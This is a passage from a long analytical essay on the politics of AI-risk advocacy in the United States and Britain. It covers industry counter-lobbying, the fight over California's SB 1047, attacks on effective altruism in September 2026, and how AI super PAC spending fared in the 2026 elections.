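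### Can people tell the groups apart?

Most voters probably can't tell moderate AI-risk groups from radical ones. Climate groups such as Friends of the Earth had been well known for decades before Just Stop Oil existed, but few people could name one AI-risk group. PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race are separate organisations with nearly interchangeable names. PauseAI US's founder and MIRI's president also both spoke at the March rally, so a hostile journalist could fairly connect MIRI, which drafts treaties, with people who picket offices.

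Legislators can more easily tell moderate groups from radical ones. A British MP who has met ControlAI's staff, or a Californian senator who has worked on a bill with Encode, can judge that group by its own conduct. The Center for AI Safety's quick break with Sherman shows that moderate groups can distance themselves somewhat when they want to. But an official who opposes regulation has a reason to treat all the groups as one, and their shared donors make that easy.

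AI protesters' low profile limits how much they can make moderate groups look reasonable or disgrace them. That could change within a day if a member of the movement killed somebody in an attack, and the public would first hear of the movement through the attacker.

### Leicht's predictions, fifteen months later

Other causes have joined the movement, as Leicht predicted, but so far they have not replaced extinction as a concern. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for the October protest, including nurses, climate activists and the Women's March, alongside Stop the AI Race. But the walkout's main demand was to freeze AI, and its web page quoted somebody who put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. The December march in London fits his prediction better. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists surveillance, copyright theft and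 environmental damage as grievances but doesn't mention extinction. However, Pull The Plug was a separate campaign, not an AI-risk group that had changed its aims.

The walkout's partners were mostly progressive organisations. This may be a bigger problem than losing the message, because de Simone hopes to appeal to both parties, which will be hard if Republicans come to see a freeze as a left-wing cause.

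Leicht seems to have been wrong that activists would get stuck on outdated technical demands. He wrote that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union, but banning superintelligence is now such a goal. The demand is simple enough that new models don't make it outdated, but it leaves legislators to decide what counts as superintelligence, and the Sanders-Casar bill shows how difficult that is.

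His warning about donors has held up better. When the White House attacked campaigners in autumn 2026, it vilified effective altruism, a movement for evidence-based giving that had supplied much of the early money and staff for expert groups. But those groups would have been open to that attack even without protests.

There is little sign yet that protesters' excesses have hurt expert groups. Eight weeks after the attack on Altman's home, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that borrowed wording from SB 53, which Encode had sponsored. The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast was about the same in September as in February, though it might have risen without the violence.

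This is a weak test of his argument because the protests were so small. In 2025, he thought the campaign against the moratorium had avoided accusations of being manufactured only because PauseAI played a tiny part in it compared with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. A movement large enough to impress legislators would also be large enough for its opponents to investigate.

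## Have the campaigns provoked an organised opposition?

The campaigns have helped provoke an organised opposition, but they did not create most of it. Technology companies and investors had money at stake in any AI rules and would probably have fought those rules anyway. AI-risk groups made some of these opponents organise sooner and gave them a specific opponent to attack. By September 2026 the President, the Pentagon and several industry-backed groups were attacking "doomers" and effective altruism.

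### Fellows in Congress and the first counter-lobby

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for government staff in this way. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was working on AI regulation with three other senators, each of whom had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that critics saw a conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. They also feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately.

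The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains and places such fellows, got its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Horizon places fellows because it thinks policymakers were slow to understand social media and will struggle with newer technologies too. Fellows work inside the office, which makes them an unusually valuable form of help in Hall and Deardorff's model and is also why outsiders objected.

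By spring 2024 the AI industry had its own lobby to counter the warnings. Politico described a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out. A year later he wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, said that AI's dangers did not include "an army of evil robots" and that his colleagues had become more realistic.

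The industry's lobbyists worked much as ControlAI does. One told reporters that Congress wanted to learn about AI and that teaching legislators was "the primary thing that we do", according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Politico credited this work with softening what legislators said. But the effect on Obernolte, if there was one, did not last. Two years later he co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend a dangerous model.

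### The alliance against SB 1047

California's SB 1047 turned this quiet lobbying into a public fight. The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the loudest opposition came in the following weeks, some of it from companies that had previously asked for regulation.

The opponents had different reasons. More than 130 startup founders and the startup investor Y Combinator warned that vague wording could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters (2024). The AI Alliance, founded by IBM and Meta, argued that the bill would burden open-source developers and make startups more dependent on the big companies' private models. A letter published by the R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), objected to regulating the development of models at all. In the Chamber of Progress' *CA Legislature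 Passes AI Bill* (2024), the trade group's policy director dismissed the idea as law based on "science fiction fantasies".

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that every major AI company was lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was, though members do not always share a trade group's position. Some opponents also made false claims. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, recalls that venture capital firms spread rumours that the bill would send startup founders to jail.

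After the veto, the investor Marc Andreessen thanked Governor Newsom for rejecting "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", according to Roll Call (2024). He was already describing the fight as one against a worldview before his firm put millions into elections.

### The founding of Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI company Perplexity. The heads of policy at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had held talks beforehand, according to a profile in The Washington Times.

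Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, justified it as a response to an existing enemy, a "vast force" that they said wanted to slow AI down, keep American workers from its benefits and create a patchwork of state rules. They said their network would be "the counterforce". In *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) also expected the network to counter the warnings of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

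The network's stated aim is one set of federal rules. Its advocacy branch, Build American AI, runs advertisements for federal regulation in place of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the network endorsed three Democrats who had said that AI needs regulation. However, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported the moratorium, which offered almost no federal rules in return.

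Leading the Future chose New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as the first states to work in, according to its launch announcement, reprinted in AlbanyCEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, California's was considering SB 53, and Illinois passed its own frontier AI law the next year. This suggests that bills the AI-risk groups worked on were among the network's main targets, though any national campaign might start in large states.

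### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from becoming a more conventional company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his side. OpenAI then subpoenaed Encode and at least six other nonprofits that had criticised it, demanding documents about their funding and their contacts with Musk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was behind the criticism.

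OpenAI had some reason to ask whether Musk was funding its critics, because he owns a rival AI company and could gain from paying them. But it also asked Encode for messages about SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's case. A small group can spend weeks answering a subpoena. Several recipients thought OpenAI meant to intimidate them, and Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, publicly criticised the subpoenas.

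Zeff reported that October that Kwon and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had each suggested that some safety advocates were acting in their own interest or on behalf of undisclosed billionaires. Sacks also accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that suited it. These accusations returned on a much larger scale a year later.

### The counter-campaign of September 2026

President Trump responded within a week of Coxon's resignation, after the heads of the largest AI companies had called for slower development. "The robots will not be taking over," he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 14 September, and he called the idea a hoax. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that he also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China.

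The Pentagon singled out effective altruism, the movement behind much of the money. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared the post. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Forlini reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm" the military. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes the posts as a deliberate effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

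Trump's allies also chose a person to blame, Dario Amodei. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser outside the White House wrote a memo about effective altruism that circulated inside it. The adviser accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal suffering, and named Amodei among the people who had built its network. The memo also listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not tie Amodei to any of them.

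Amodei denies being a member of the movement. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said she does not identify with the term, though her husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety. The administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over other matters that year, and sources told Curi and Caputo that White House staff thought the company employed too many Democrats. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had also called for slower development, but none of them became the main target.

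The Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals in public activities, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. This may matter more than the insults. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, believes the warning was aimed at opponents of AI and data centres, since Trump had begun blaming China for that opposition two days earlier. The warning names no particular protest. If prosecutors used it against AI protesters, volunteer groups would have the most to fear, because they have little money for lawyers.

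The administration's policy did not closely match its rhetoric. By the end of that month, Trump had signed the voluntary safety accord alongside Amodei. By mid-October, a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on AI risks, including loss of control, and asked Emil Michael to set up an incident-reporting system, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

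It is also unclear whether the attacks changed anyone's mind. Forlini cites Politico's September poll to suggest that worry about AI grew after the attacks began, but Politico published that poll only two days after Trump's remarks to Huang, too soon for it to show much effect.

### Who was posting the attacks?

In Model Republic, Tyler Johnston tried to trace the online part of the campaign. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, has an interest in the findings because it campaigns against AI companies' conduct and was one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed. With the help of AI tools, Johnston searched Twitter for keywords and collected more than 10,000 posts. He identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (a nonprofit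 that tests frontier models), and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

All nine had been around for a long time, and all spiked straight after Coxon's resignation. Amodei's essay calling for slower development probably contributed, especially to the attacks on METR. The busiest accounts included:

- Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two industry-linked political groups;
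- Alliance for the Future, a group that opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors;
- Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political work;
- the White House, and the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to it.

Johnston concluded that the industry and its political allies had produced and amplified much of the attack. He also found that commentators with no known industry ties had posted heavily, as had a few people on the left who think safety fears are marketing for AI companies.

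The analysis is good evidence that industry-linked accounts took part and that the attacks rose together. It is weaker evidence of a coordinated plan, because dozens of people who dislike the same thing will post about it when it is in the news. Johnston also chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his sample cannot show what share of the hostility came from industry. He did not count posts by safety advocates, which presumably also spiked that week.

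Later reporting found firmer signs of organisation. More than 80 influencers were probably paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers", according to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*. Few disclosed a sponsor, but one post, labelled as an advertisement, named Build American AI. Radauskas (2026) covered the same campaigns in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*. AI-safety groups also recruit online creators, including the hosts of the science channel Veritasium, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

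### How good is the critics' case?

Some of the criticism would be valid even if industry had paid for all of it. A few donors supply a large part of the money for AI-risk groups, and the groups, fellows and researchers they have funded cite each other. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so the same foundation had funded a leading developer and people who wanted to regulate it.

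The groups have not always made their ties obvious. Humans First presents itself as a popular movement and appeals to conservatives. The conservative writer Joe Allen says he discussed creating it with the leaders of the Center for AI Safety in the summer of 2025, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Allen sincerely shares many of their worries, but a senator who hears from both organisations might reasonably want to know that one helped start the other.

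Coxon's story drew a similar complaint. Goertzel, an AI researcher who is himself trying to build human-level AI, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had feared AI for years before he joined the companies, and was not an ordinary programmer who became alarmed at work. He adds that friends in the movement helped to publicise Coxon's exit. Goertzel accepts that the fear is genuine, and Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares, which also suggests conviction. But Coxon was a less independent witness than some early coverage implied.

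The most important criticism for policy is that many of the experts share one worldview. A legislator learns less from ten specialists who all call a risk serious if they trained in the same community and have the same donors than if they reached that view separately. A 2024 survey reported by Forlini found that effective altruists had an average age of 32, more than two thirds were men, and 70% leaned left. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) applies this criticism to the proposal to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies. It warns that a partisan class of experts could gain control over the technology in the name of safety, as it says happened with social media.

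Its evidence is much weaker than its argument. It mentions that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR tests models well. Funding evaluators with different backgrounds would be a better response to a narrow group of experts. The worry about extinction also comes from outside this community, since Hinton spent years at Google and resigned to warn about AI.

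Critics on the left object to effective altruism for another reason. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Silicon Valley's rich embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Axios that the movement's beliefs were "crazy". So hostility to effective altruism does not come only from the White House, though industry money has amplified it. The opponents also have a few very rich donors and groups that hide their funding.

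### Would the opposition have formed anyway?

The best evidence that the campaigns created opposition comes from SB 1047. California's legislators considered dozens of AI bills in 2024, and none drew more hostility from technology companies and investors, according to Local News Matters. The state, the year and most of the companies were the same for every bill, so something about SB 1047 itself must explain the extra hostility. The reason may be that AI-risk groups sponsored it, but its penalties were also unusually large, and a copyright bill with equally large penalties might have met the same resistance.

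The opponents' stated motives also fit this view. Andreessen cited "doomerism", and Leading the Future's founders cited a force that wanted to slow AI down. But people who raise money for a political fund have a reason to name a frightening enemy, whatever their donors want.

Cryptocurrency is a useful comparison because no one was campaigning against it as a threat to human survival. Andreessen Horowitz was still one of the largest donors to Fairshake, the industry's super PAC, and Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, was Fairshake's spokesman. The same investors built a similar organisation, with one of the same strategists, to resist ordinary financial regulation. They would probably have done the same for AI as soon as any costly law looked likely.

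Lobbying on AI also extends far beyond the companies that build frontier models. The number of lobbyists hired to work on AI rose by 120% in 2023, according to Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, but only about a fifth worked for the technology industry. The rest represented banks, hospitals, telephone companies and others, which had little to fear from a law about extinction risk. The rise followed both ChatGPT and the first open letters, so one cannot tell from the timing alone which caused it. By 2025, spending on AI lobbying had reached a record $130 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026).

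Technology companies were already experienced at lobbying. Meta spent $24.2 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and the industry lobbied that year on issues including children's safety, privacy and patents, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025).

Trade rules have provoked similar tactics. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) describes how more than a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act in suspiciously similar posts in January 2026. The bill concerns Chinese power. It would keep advanced chips out of China, and chipmakers would lose sales if it passed. The comparison is imperfect because many effective altruists also favour limits on chip exports, but chipmakers would have the same reason to oppose those limits even if no AI-risk group existed.

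On this evidence, the campaigns probably had a modest effect on how much money the opposition raised and a larger effect on when and where it spent that money. The September attacks were more clearly provoked, since they followed the warnings within days. But a departing employee and the heads of AI companies provoked them, so an AI-risk group that had stayed silent that month would probably have come under attack anyway.

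### Is the issue becoming partisan?

When SB 1047 was before California's legislature, support and opposition did not follow party lines. The Democrat Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill and Elon Musk supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 united both parties, though mostly for reasons other than extinction risk. That September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal testing programme for advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 also had one sponsor from each party, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

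The sponsors of the bill to ban superintelligence are progressives who want Democratic presidential candidates to make the ban a priority, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). The AI-risk groups' strongest demand has therefore become a cause of the Democratic left in Congress, while the milder transparency laws still have sponsors in both parties.

Political money is also dividing by party. Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties, but Innovation Council Action, which has Sacks's approval, planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans only, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. On the other side, Blavity reported that a leader of the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by technology workers and unions, said it aimed to resist an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology sector.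 That message may win over Democrats, but it gives Republicans a reason to see AI rules as an attack on their president.

Most Democrats had not yet emphasised the issue. In *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, Hashim describes an analysis in which only 0.7% of Democrats' fundraising emails were substantially about AI. The emails that did discuss AI mostly presented it as a tool of the rich.

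Republicans remain divided on AI regulation. According to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026), conservative groups formed the Alliance for a Better Future in March 2026, just after the White House proposed light rules, to demand tougher ones on AI and children's safety online. Some conservatives want more than child protection. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a movement of AI sceptics on the right who worry about both immediate harms and threats to humanity's existence.

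Voters show early signs of dividing by party. In May, the shares of Democrats and Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast differed by 5 points. By late September, after two weeks of attacks from the White House, they differed by 22, though different pollsters ran the two surveys. People often follow their party's leaders on subjects they know little about. But liberals and conservatives had been growing further apart on the risk of extinction from AI since 2023, so Trump did not start the divergence.

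The most fearful voters are still spread evenly between the parties. In Politico's mid-September poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, according to Hashim and colleagues. Even in AP-NORC's September poll, a majority of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Democrats will need votes from some Republicans in Congress, because they cannot override a Trump veto on their own.

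## Did spending on elections help either side?

Neither side gained much from its spending in 2026. The industry's network helped defeat a candidate who wrote a New York AI law, but the winner promised to pursue similar laws. The rival network, which Anthropic helps to fund, lost its most expensive race. In November, most Republicans backed by AI money in close races lost, but so did most other Republicans in close races.

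### How the two networks are built

Leading the Future is a super PAC that mostly passes money to other super PACs, which buy the advertisements. These include Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Just before the election, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission. The network had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

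Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the nonprofit Public First Action in 2025. It wants more transparency from frontier AI developers, supports export controls on advanced chips, and opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. It funds three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First PAC supports both. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and had given it a total of $40 million by November.

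Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). But the nonprofit Public First Action gave its super PACs $24.3 million, according to Koltai's figures. If the condition covered both of Anthropic's gifts, that money came from other donors, whom the nonprofit does not have to name. Anthropic's gifts could still have helped the election work by paying for other things those donors would otherwise have had to fund.

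Leading the Future's spending is also hard to trace. It sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Several smaller groups also spent money on campaigning about AI. The Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together favour regulation. The Alliance for a Better Future's position is less clear. It began by demanding tougher rules, but *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists it as an ally of Leading the Future, and its advertisement in Kansas promoted AI and warned about left-wing politicians who would regulate it.

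### How much did each side spend?

The most quoted figure, $250 million, combines AI and cryptocurrency money. Molly White, a researcher who tracks both, puts crypto's part at $170 million in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), which leaves about $80 million for AI. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a similar figure from White's tracker of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

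Gage used a different tracker, run by Transformer, which had counted $72.3 million in spending by 6 November. The industry's side had spent $27.9 million, and the groups that favour regulation had spent $44.4 million. Committees had until 3 December to file their post-election reports, so these totals may rise.

The supporters of regulation therefore spent over 50% more than the industry, at least on federal candidates, although the industry had raised far more. Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but they ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Some of the difference went to state politics, including a group backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and some may have gone to advertisements about policy. The public filings do not account for all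 of it.

Totals for each network are rougher. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, put Leading the Future's spending at $23.5 million by late June. The group spent about $10 million more on the general election, bringing its total to about $33 million, somewhat above Transformer's count for the whole industry side. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates, so Public First's share was about $27 million. Its full total is between that and the $44.4 million for all the groups on its side.

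### The fight over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in the 12th district, in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary would decide it. Leading the Future made him its first target because of the law. He was not close to being the front-runner then, and the attack boosted his campaign, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

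Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million to support him, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million from all the pro-safety super PACs. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks implies about $13 million from Public First. By any of these counts, much more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. But his main opponent, Micah Lasher, received $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

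Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies", "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and he pledged to pursue much the same rules as Bores.

Each side explained the result in its own favour. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that Leading the Future had not celebrated the loss, and took this as a sign that it knew it was not responsible. Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, the trade group that opposed SB 1047, thought Carson and his allies were making excuses. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he said in a news story reprinted by Encode AI. Bores said the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

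The attack may well have helped Bores at first by making a little-known candidate widely known as the one the AI industry feared. It also brought in millions of dollars from the other side. But Lasher was expected to win anyway, so the result doesn't show that the industry's money beat Bores. It also doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation, since Lasher supported it.

Leading the Future kept one candidate with experience writing AI laws out of Congress, but the district will still have a representative who wants such laws. Public First lost at greater expense, spending about twice as much on one primary as MIRI spent on all its work in 2025.

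Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant as a signal to other politicians. The industry wants them to expect an attack if they push for regulation without its input, and Public First wants them to expect support. A legislator could draw either lesson from the Bores race, or decide it is safer to avoid the subject.

### November's close races

The table shows the competitive races with AI money that had a result when *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) listed them on 4 November. Some of the money went to the primary, so a group's candidate may have won the nomination with its support and then lost in November.

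| Race | AI money | November result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future's network | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican), from the Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary, from Public First | Marques lost |
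| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican), from the Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in the primary, from a smaller pro-regulation group | Rutinel won |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from the Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
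| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary, from Public First | Ricketts won |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican), from the Alliance for a Better Future | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican), from the Alliance for a Better Future | Marshall lost |

The industry spent more on the South Carolina race than on any other competitive general election race, and Stan gives a higher figure for that spending, $4.8 million. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

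White looked at twelve competitive races with results and found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the loser in nine. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These totals provide little evidence about AI spending, because $64 million of the $74.7 million came from crypto groups in a single Ohio Senate race. AI super PACs spent less than $8 million on losing candidates in White's table.

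Most of Leading the Future's general election money went to safe seats. When Sledge counted in late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, even though the network still had $34 million available. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

### Why win rates mislead

A group that gives small sums to candidates who are certain to win can claim an impressive record without changing any result. White therefore separates races by how forecasters rated them beforehand, counting a race as competitive if they called it a toss-up or thought it only leaned to one side.

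The method makes a large difference to the measured success of Fairshake, the crypto super PAC. Its spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had supported candidates who lost.

The AI networks' win rates don't account for how much they spent on each candidate. By early July, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of 26 decided primaries, according to a CNBC article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Public First's candidates had won 10 of 11, but the one who lost, Bores, had received roughly half of the money Public First spent in the primaries.

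Adding the Bores primary to the races in the table gives a rough comparison of how much of each network's money was on the winning side:

Public First: ($0.6m + $0.26m) ÷ ($0.6m + $0.26m + $0.96m + $15m) = about 5%

Leading the Future: $8.1m ÷ ($8.1m + $4.1m + $0.5m) = about 64%

The industry did much better by this measure. But the comparison covers only a few contests, leaves out other competitive primaries, and depends almost entirely on New York. It also counts Lasher's victory as a success for Leading the Future, although he wants to regulate AI.

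### Is opposing AI regulation now a liability?

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Gage reports that all the targets of two of the smaller pro-regulation groups lost, six for Tomorrow Together and five for the Guardrails Alliance.

Those records are less impressive than they would be in an ordinary year, because any group that opposed Republicans in close races was likely to do well, whatever its position on AI. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) shows that one of the main Republican super PACs for Senate races spent only 3% of its $345.1 million backing winners, while a Democratic counterpart spent all of its $281.5 million backing winners. According to Yglesias's *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (2026), Democrats also did about four points better than public information had suggested.

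A candidate's party also explains the losses better than their position on AI does. Most Republicans funded by either AI camp lost, including Marques, whom Public First had supported. A fair test would compare Republicans in similar districts who took different positions on AI, which a count of wins and losses cannot do.

Voters' opposition to data centres is clearer. They voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by an average of 49 points according to Fortune. These votes are better evidence than the congressional races because people voted directly on data centres rather than choosing between parties. But someone can oppose a data centre over noise or electricity bills and have no opinion about testing frontier models.

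In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't measure how many people cared about AI safety. Writing for the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) acknowledge in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. More voters named other factors, such as corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. In June, the polling firm Blue Rose Research had ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue.

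The advertisements gave voters little reason to judge candidates on AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. A voter could have seen many of these advertisements without learning that AI companies or their investors had an interest in the race.

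The results are therefore weak evidence that opposing regulation loses elections, but better evidence that candidates can support it and still win. Lasher won after promising AI rules, and Doug Fiefia won in Utah after defying the White House over his bill. In Illinois, La Shawn Ford, who had supported state laws on both AI and crypto, won his primary even though Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million against him (Fortune, 2026).

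### Can AI companies copy the crypto industry?

The crypto industry raised more than $197 million for the 2024 elections and spent at least $133 million on federal races, according to The Intercept (2024). The industry's best-known target, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, lost his seat. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, claimed credit, and the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career".

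Few voters had chosen a candidate because of crypto. An opinion article in DL News argued that the industry's money had mattered, rather than a bloc of crypto voters, and that the industry had not spent it on openly promoting crypto. Brown might have lost anyway in a state that Trump won easily. But even if Fairshake had not caused his defeat, its spending could influence other legislators if they feared that it might spend as much against them. Few of their voters followed the issue, so they could give the industry what it wanted with little political risk.

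Leading the Future copied this model. The day before the New York primary, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the model does not work for AI. One likely reason is that many more people have opinions about AI, and most of them want rules. A legislator who gives in to the industry may avoid hostile ads but give an opponent an easy line of attack. Being targeted by the industry can also help a politician, as Bores and Fiefia found.

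The crypto industry's approach to election spending now looks weaker. Brown returned to the Senate in 2026 despite the $64 million that crypto groups spent on his race, which gives legislators less reason to fear the crypto or AI industry. But he ran in a strong Democratic year, and the same money might matter more in a closer one.

No member of Congress has yet clearly changed position on AI because of either network's spending. Such a change would be hard to detect, since a legislator who quietly drops an idea for a bill leaves no record. The visible movement is towards more restrictions. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* describes candidates of both parties who campaigned on limiting technology, including Marsha Blackburn, who ran for governor of Tennessee on a promise to keep phones out of schools. Sam Altman, whose company's president is one of Leading the Future's largest donors,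 said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

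## Would the proposed rules concentrate power in companies or governments?

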